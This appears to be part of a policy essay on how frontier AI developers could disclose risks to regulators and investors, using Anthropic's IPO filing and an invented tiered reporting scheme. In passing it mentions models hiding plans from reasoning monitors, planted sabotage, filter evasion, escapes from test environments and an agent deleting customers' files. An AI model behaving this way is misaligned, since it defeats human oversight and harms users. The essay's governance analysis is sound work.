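In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger to sound like a normal company. He called such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thought some parts still mattered. He wrote this on 28 October, before either amendment.

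The October warnings give his complaint some support. Public companies rarely warn about existential risk, but OpenAI could copy this warning verbatim. It also gave investors no sense of the odds. In September, a Semafor column, *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), discussed how Anthropic's lawyers might handle the subject and mentioned an Anthropic employee who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. By KPMG's reading, a chance that high is no longer remote. But the estimate was one person's opinion about AI in general, and investors couldn't treat it as the company's view of its own models.

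Other risk factors were more specific. They covered the company's conflict with the Trump administration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), and Mowshowitz points to a discussion of problems with how Anthropic retains data from users of its Fable model. Investors could also read about actual misbehaviour, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police, in the incident report Anthropic had published 17 days before the prospectus.

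The threshold statement is the least boilerplate disclosure by these tests. No other company could copy it, because it refers to Anthropic's own policy and research. Anthropic also changed its meaning within eight days, whereas after an AI incident companies usually leave a warning unchanged or only reword it. It is still a thin disclosure, because it omits the estimated speed-up and the evidence behind it, and investors had to go to METR's report for a number.

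The share sale probably brought the information out sooner. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next regular one after August could have come as late as February 2027. The policy also requires an update between reports if the company releases a significantly more capable model or has an internal one that could pose significantly greater risks, but the company decides whether a model meets either condition. A company selling shares has a stronger reason to keep its prospectus current, since investors can sue if it leaves out something material.

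### What investors did

Anthropic's expected value was already falling before it mentioned the threshold. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reported in October that investors expected the company to seek a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from $2 trillion in August. The day after the second amendment, Euronews' *What we know about AI giant Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO plans* (2026) put the target at up to $1.4 trillion.

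The threshold statement evidently didn't deter investors, who then paid more than Anthropic had forecast. The company had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, and the following week it set the price at $83, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. At that price, selling all 825 million shares on offer would raise about $68.5 billion.

Investors may even have welcomed it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. To a shareholder, faster research can mean better products sooner. We can't isolate this effect in the price, because investors were also reacting to quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

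California officials were considering the same danger. On 18 November, eight days after the second amendment, they published their recommendation that the state should be able to limit recursive self-improvement. The dates don't show that the filing influenced the recommendation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on the industry to slow down in September. Scripps News had also reported METR's finding to a general audience, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), on the day METR published it.

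## Designing disclosure tiers for AI risks

The FASB wrote its three tiers for losses that a company would pay with its own money. A dangerous AI model would mostly hurt people unconnected to the developer, and the developer's accounts would include only the damage it had to pay for. The law may also limit that payment. For example, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators owe after a radiation accident to the most insurance the industry can obtain (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). If an AI developer's liability were capped at $500 million and its model did $50 billion of damage, its accounts would include at most 1% of the loss.

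A kettle manufacturer can estimate warranty claims from years of repair records, but AI developers have no comparable record of disasters. Some other dangerous industries do use numerical limits. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

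The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop where some experts saw problems with setting similar limits for AI, because models are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. AI also lacks a natural unit of exposure. Flight-hours are much alike, but one user may ask a model for a recipe while another runs a thousand copies of it for a week.

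The lawyers who opposed the FASB's drafts feared that published estimates would cost the company money by helping plaintiffs. Disclosing an AI risk can also endanger people outside the company, because a published account of how a model gets past a safety filter could help someone attack them.

A lawsuit eventually ends, and the SEC can then compare the result with what the company told investors. Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk will never be tested this way. If a developer correctly reports fifty independent risks at 1% each, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens. If the true figure is 3%, that chance is still 22%. A regulator therefore can't learn much from the fact that none of the risks has happened, and has to judge an estimate mainly by the evidence behind it.

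### Published proposals and their triggers

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) makes the proposal closest to accounting. It recommends that the SEC add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, modelled on the one for cyberattacks, and add a permanent section on AI to annual reports. A company would file the form when an AI failure or change had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. The paper's examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

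Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned business deals or financial results, and a language model classified about two-thirds of the filings it could read as being positive. Companies evidently use the form mainly to announce good news about AI, though the filings can't show how many incidents companies left out.

This trigger would miss the invented test on biology students, because the result has no immediate effect on the developer's business. Strauss and colleagues chose this trigger because, they argue, courts and investors already understand material effects, whereas capability thresholds are abstract and arbitrary. Under their rule, investors would learn about commercial failures, but a danger to other people could go undisclosed until it became expensive for the company.

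*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that developers use for their own research, training and other sensitive work. It proposes that developers report whenever they significantly change how they use such models, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. The highest-priority items would include how far an internal model's abilities exceed those of public models, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

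"Significant change" is vague, and Charnock and colleagues want a more concrete trigger. They discuss one from Delaney and colleagues (2026), under which a developer would update its report whenever a change invalidated its published safety case. The report's length would depend on how much the risk had grown. If a model's risks hadn't changed, its quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the old case.

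*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) combines three triggers for reporting within a government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors at regular intervals, each time they scaled up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The abilities that require a report should be well below those that would require a pause, so that leaders have time to react. Leaving this gap makes just as much sense when a company reports to a regulator.

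*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines thresholds that, unlike any of these triggers, are defined by probability. For example, a rule might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it directly specifies how much risk is too much. But developers have little incident data from which to estimate the risk, and they have an incentive to underestimate it. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. It also describes stacked thresholds, where crossing one could require a developer to notify a regulator.

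Developers have made little progress towards such numbers since then. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but Stelling and colleagues found no probability attached to this definition. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described the thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and judged phrases such as "meaningful uplift" too imprecise to enforce consistently.

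### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is an invented example of how disclosure tiers for AI risks could work. It sets lower probability thresholds for greater possible harms, and lower thresholds for reporting to a regulator than for making a public statement.

| Possible harm within a year | Confidential report due at | Public disclosure due at |
|---|---|---|
| Limited: $20 million to $200 million in damage, or 1 to 10 people killed or seriously injured | 5% | 50% |
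| Serious: $200 million to $1 billion, or 11 to 50 people | 0.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophic: more than $1 billion, or more than 50 people | 0.1% | 5% |

The percentages come from the formula p* = C/B, where C is the cost of disclosure and B is the damage a timely warning would avert. B is assumed to be the lowest dollar figure in each band. C is assumed to be $1 million for a confidential report, and $10 million, $20 million and $50 million for publication in the three bands, on the assumption that details of a more dangerous ability are more useful to attackers. If a warning would avert only a tenth as much harm, every threshold should be ten times higher. The percentages are therefore much less certain than the overall pattern.

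Thresholds can't simply be copied from other industries because, according to Koessler and colleagues, the accepted probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies widely between them. It is less controversial that the threshold should fall as the stakes rise. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, calls this a basic principle of risk management that people easily forget in public debate.

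The formula can also produce thresholds too low to use. For a harm of $100 billion, a report that costs $1 million would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 100,000, and no developer can estimate a risk that precisely. The scheme's lowest threshold is therefore 0.1%.

The probability must refer to a defined event. Here it is the chance, within twelve months, of harm that would not have happened without help from AI, counting all of a model's users together and assuming the developer's planned safeguards are in place. Many developers instead measure how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

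Experts have shown some support for reporting privately more readily than publicly. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Telling an independent public body that a model had exceeded a capability threshold scored 1.16, and telling the government scored 1.04. Public disclosure scored 0.81, though that question covered thresholds of every kind. Respondents from private companies expressed much less support than the others for telling a public body, at 0.5 compared with 1.33.

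### Three findings in the scheme

The first finding concerns a likely but limited harm. A developer discovers that its coding agent sometimes deletes customers' files, and its engineers estimate a 60% chance that the deletions will cost customers a total of $30 million over the next year. The estimate exceeds both triggers for limited harm, so the developer must tell the regulator and the public. Customers can then back up their files, and attackers learn almost nothing. Under the accounting rule, the developer might not have to disclose the problem if its contracts made customers bear the loss.

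The second is the test on biology students. After seeing the results, the developer's experts estimate a 1% chance that someone will use the model in an attack that kills more than 50 people. An accountant would probably call that chance "remote". In the scheme, it is ten times the trigger for a confidential report but below the 5% trigger for publication. The regulator therefore receives the test results and can ask for stronger filters or a later release, but the public doesn't learn which steps of the procedure the model explained best.

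Even if a public notice disclosed only that a report existed, rivals might infer that the developer had made progress, as in Ding's model. Instead, the regulator could publish combined figures for all developers once a year, as California plans to do for incidents.

The third is the doubt about the monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Nobody at the company knows whether the model could carry out a catastrophic plan without writing it down. Some staff put the chance at 0.01% and others at 10%. At the lowest estimate the company wouldn't have to report the risk, and at the highest it would have to make a public statement. If the scheme had only probability tiers, the company would have to choose a number and would have an incentive to choose a low one.

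### A duty to report what a developer can't rule out

A separate class for such findings would remove that choice. The developer would report confidentially that it can't rule out a catastrophic risk above 0.1%. It would describe the tests it ran, how large a danger those tests could have missed, and what evidence would settle the question. The accounting rule's treatment of probable losses that a company can't estimate is a precedent. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, 25 days before it confirmed them.

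Well-supported risk estimates should be kept separate from unknown risks mainly because they call for different responses. A regulator may want stronger safeguards if a developer has good evidence for a 1% risk, but should first want better tests if the developer has no idea what the risk is. If the developer reported "1%" in both cases, the regulator couldn't tell them apart. Made-up numbers would also distort later checks of how accurate the developer's real estimates were.

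Developers could fill this class of disclosure with boilerplate, because they can never rule out a risk completely. For example, about 3,000 novices would have to try and fail to plan an attack with a developer's model before the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would succeed.

A rule could limit the class to doubts that arise from a specific test result or gap in a safety case. "Our monitor missed 4 of 50 planted sabotage attempts, and we don't know why" would qualify, but "AI may pose unknown risks" would not. Each entry could expire after 90 days. By then, the developer would have to give a range of probabilities or explain what still prevents it from doing so, and the regulator could order an outside test at the developer's expense.

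### How doubt about a safety case enters the estimate

Rough numbers can go further with the monitor than they first appear to. A developer's estimate of a risk usually assumes that its safety case is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't:

total risk = (chance the case is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance the case is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

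Suppose the safety case is 95% likely to be sound. If it is sound, the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and if it is flawed, the risk is 20%. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. This is eleven times the figure in the safety case, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the case is flawed.

| Chance the case is sound | Risk if sound | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
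|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 4.1% |

The second row shows that a developer gains little by perfecting the safeguards its case already covers, and the third shows that checking the case itself helps much more. In the last row, a new test has shown that the model can control its written reasoning, and confidence in the monitor has fallen to 80%. The developer's estimate of the risk has almost quadrupled, even though it hasn't seen the model do anything harmful.

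All five totals lead to the same decision in the scheme, which is to report to the regulator but not publish. The developer can therefore follow the scheme without knowing whether the risk is 0.2% or 4.1%.

In a more extreme example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues developed this method partly for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly concludes that the upper limit on the collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment was wrong.

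A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. That possibility matters when the estimate is 40%, but an estimate of 0.1% can be too high by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it could be too low by much more.

A basis for the 95% is harder to find. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a sample from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Nobody has comparable figures for AI safety cases. In the example, even if the risk with a sound case were only 0.01%, the developer would have to be more than 99.5% sure of the case to bring the total below the 0.1% trigger, and few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence.

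Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but producing the numbers can improve the safety case. A developer can also add a second argument. If the second argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is 0.5%, and the total risk drops from 1.1% to about 0.2%. A second monitor that reads the same written reasoning as the first would not be independent, because a model that hid its plan from one could hide it from both.

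### Protecting the tiers from known failures

A developer can split a 34% risk into ten 4% risks and stay below a 5% threshold. Pooling related risks before comparing them with the threshold prevents this. Koessler and colleagues describe a precedent in which the US Federal Aviation Administration replaced three separate limits with one pooled limit. In an AI report, the developer would list which harms depend on the same safeguard and give their combined risk. If it didn't know how much the risks overlapped, it would give a range and use the top of it to decide whether to report.

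Pooling makes the report longer, which could cause the dilution that Fanning found. A standard form could list the risks in order of expected harm, with the most serious one on its own page and the minor ones in a table at the back. The form would leave no space for a company to say that the law forced it to list everything. The regulator's staff would also rate each finding separately before judging the model as a whole.

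Late jumps are harder to prevent. General Motors' procedures often skipped the middle tier for recalls, and Anthropic took about three months to go from "not yet by a factor of 2" to a threshold being met. Developers should therefore record each estimate with its date, the previous figure and the reason for the change. A log might show 0.3% in March, 0.8% in April after testers got past a filter, and 2% in May after they did it again with less effort. The regulator could see the trend long before the risk reached 5%. If the estimate jumped from 0.1% to 6% without new evidence, the regulator would have reason to ask what the developer had known in between.

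A developer's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe may never be tested, so the log could also include forecasts of smaller events that can be checked. The developer could predict, for example, whether outside testers will defeat a filter within 40 hours, or how its next model will score on a dangerous-capability test. After a few dozen such forecasts, the regulator would know whether the developer tends to be too optimistic. This wouldn't prove that its catastrophe estimates were equally biased, but it would be better evidence about them than a clean record.

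None of this helps if the developer underestimates a model's abilities. Outside testers make it harder to do this deliberately, which narrows the gap between the official and shadow standards. Of the 98 statements in Schuett and colleagues' survey, experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56).

Such access has become more realistic since the survey. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let METR assess the risks of their most capable internal models. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Access works best against gaming if the testers choose some of the tests, because a developer can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about.

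### False precision, hazardous details and lawsuits

Critics think numerical thresholds give guesses undeserved authority. Participants in the OECD workshop pointed out that numbers can hide value judgements about how safe is safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to price. The scheme above has the second weakness, because it covers deaths and damage but not, for example, the loss of privacy or other rights.

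Price answers that anyone deciding what to do about a risk must work with rough probabilities, since doing nothing is also a decision. Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because readers interpret "remote" as very different probabilities. The scheme also requires only judging which side of a threshold a risk is on, which is easier than estimating its exact size. Even so, the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, with an average response of 0.00. Automatic reporting is easier to defend, because a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

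Deliberate underestimates are a bigger problem than imprecise estimates. The same experts were very worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). Price recalls that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A trigger of 0.1% would have required a report based on the engineers' figure, which was ten times higher than the trigger, but not on the managers'. A rule could require a report as soon as any one of several named technical assessors puts the risk above the trigger. This would produce more false alarms, but a confidential false alarm does fairly little harm.

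The best argument for the confidential tier is that some information is too hazardous to publish, but confidential reporting has its own risks. Charnock and colleagues think developers can share sensitive details through the secure channels that auditors already use. But if every developer did so, the regulator would hold the industry's most dangerous findings, which spies and criminals would want to steal. To reduce that risk, developers could describe in the initial report what the model achieved without explaining how. Inspectors who needed the method could read it on the developer's premises.

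Developers' lawyers would also worry about written estimates. After an attack, a plaintiff could show a jury that the company had put the risk at 1% and released the model anyway. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces responsible developers' legal exposure because it helps them show that they took reasonable care. Silence can also be risky. In a 1932 American case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

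This argument is convincing for a developer that found a risk and dealt with it. It is little reassurance to one that did nothing, and rules shouldn't be designed to reassure that developer. But fear of lawsuits can also stop a careful company from looking for risks. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

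One compromise would bar plaintiffs from using the confidential report itself as evidence but let them obtain the underlying test results and emails. The protection should apply only to specific, timely reports, so that it doesn't encourage long lists of risks, as the legal protection for risk factors does.

### Triggers that don't need a probability

Many of these difficulties arise because the developer's own estimate decides whether it has to report. A rule could instead require a report after an event that other people can check. Many items on Form 8-K already work this way. A company that goes bankrupt must file, and it doesn't first have to consider whether bankruptcy is material. For AI, the list of events could include:

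- the theft of a model's weights
- a model's escape from a test environment or its unauthorised access to someone else's system
- a score above a set level on a listed dangerous-capability test
- a result that contradicts a claim on which the safety case depends
- the first use of a new model inside the company, and every 90 days after that.

The first two would have covered incidents that California's law probably didn't. Event triggers also leave less room for the kind of avoidance Towery found in tax reporting. A developer can still avoid a test, but the 90-day report would show that it hadn't run one.

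Capability scores have another advantage over probabilities because other laboratories can repeat the test. This is largely why Koessler and colleagues would rely on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

Lists of events go out of date as models gain abilities that nobody thought to include, and developers can train or test a model in ways that keep its score just below the disclosure threshold. A score also doesn't measure how many people will use the model or how well its safeguards work, so the same result may be nearly harmless in a model that twenty researchers use under supervision and very dangerous in one that anyone can download.

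A rule can require a report when certain events occur and use probabilities to decide what happens next. If a model's weights were stolen, the developer would have to tell the regulator within a day, with no estimate required, and could send its estimate of the danger a week later. The estimate would help determine how urgently the regulator acts and whether the public should know. The 0.1% trigger would still apply to dangers that no listed event covers.

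In the biology example, the students' results would go to the regulator because the test was on the list. Whether the developer's experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% or its managers insisted on 0.01%, the regulator would have the results and could make its own estimate.
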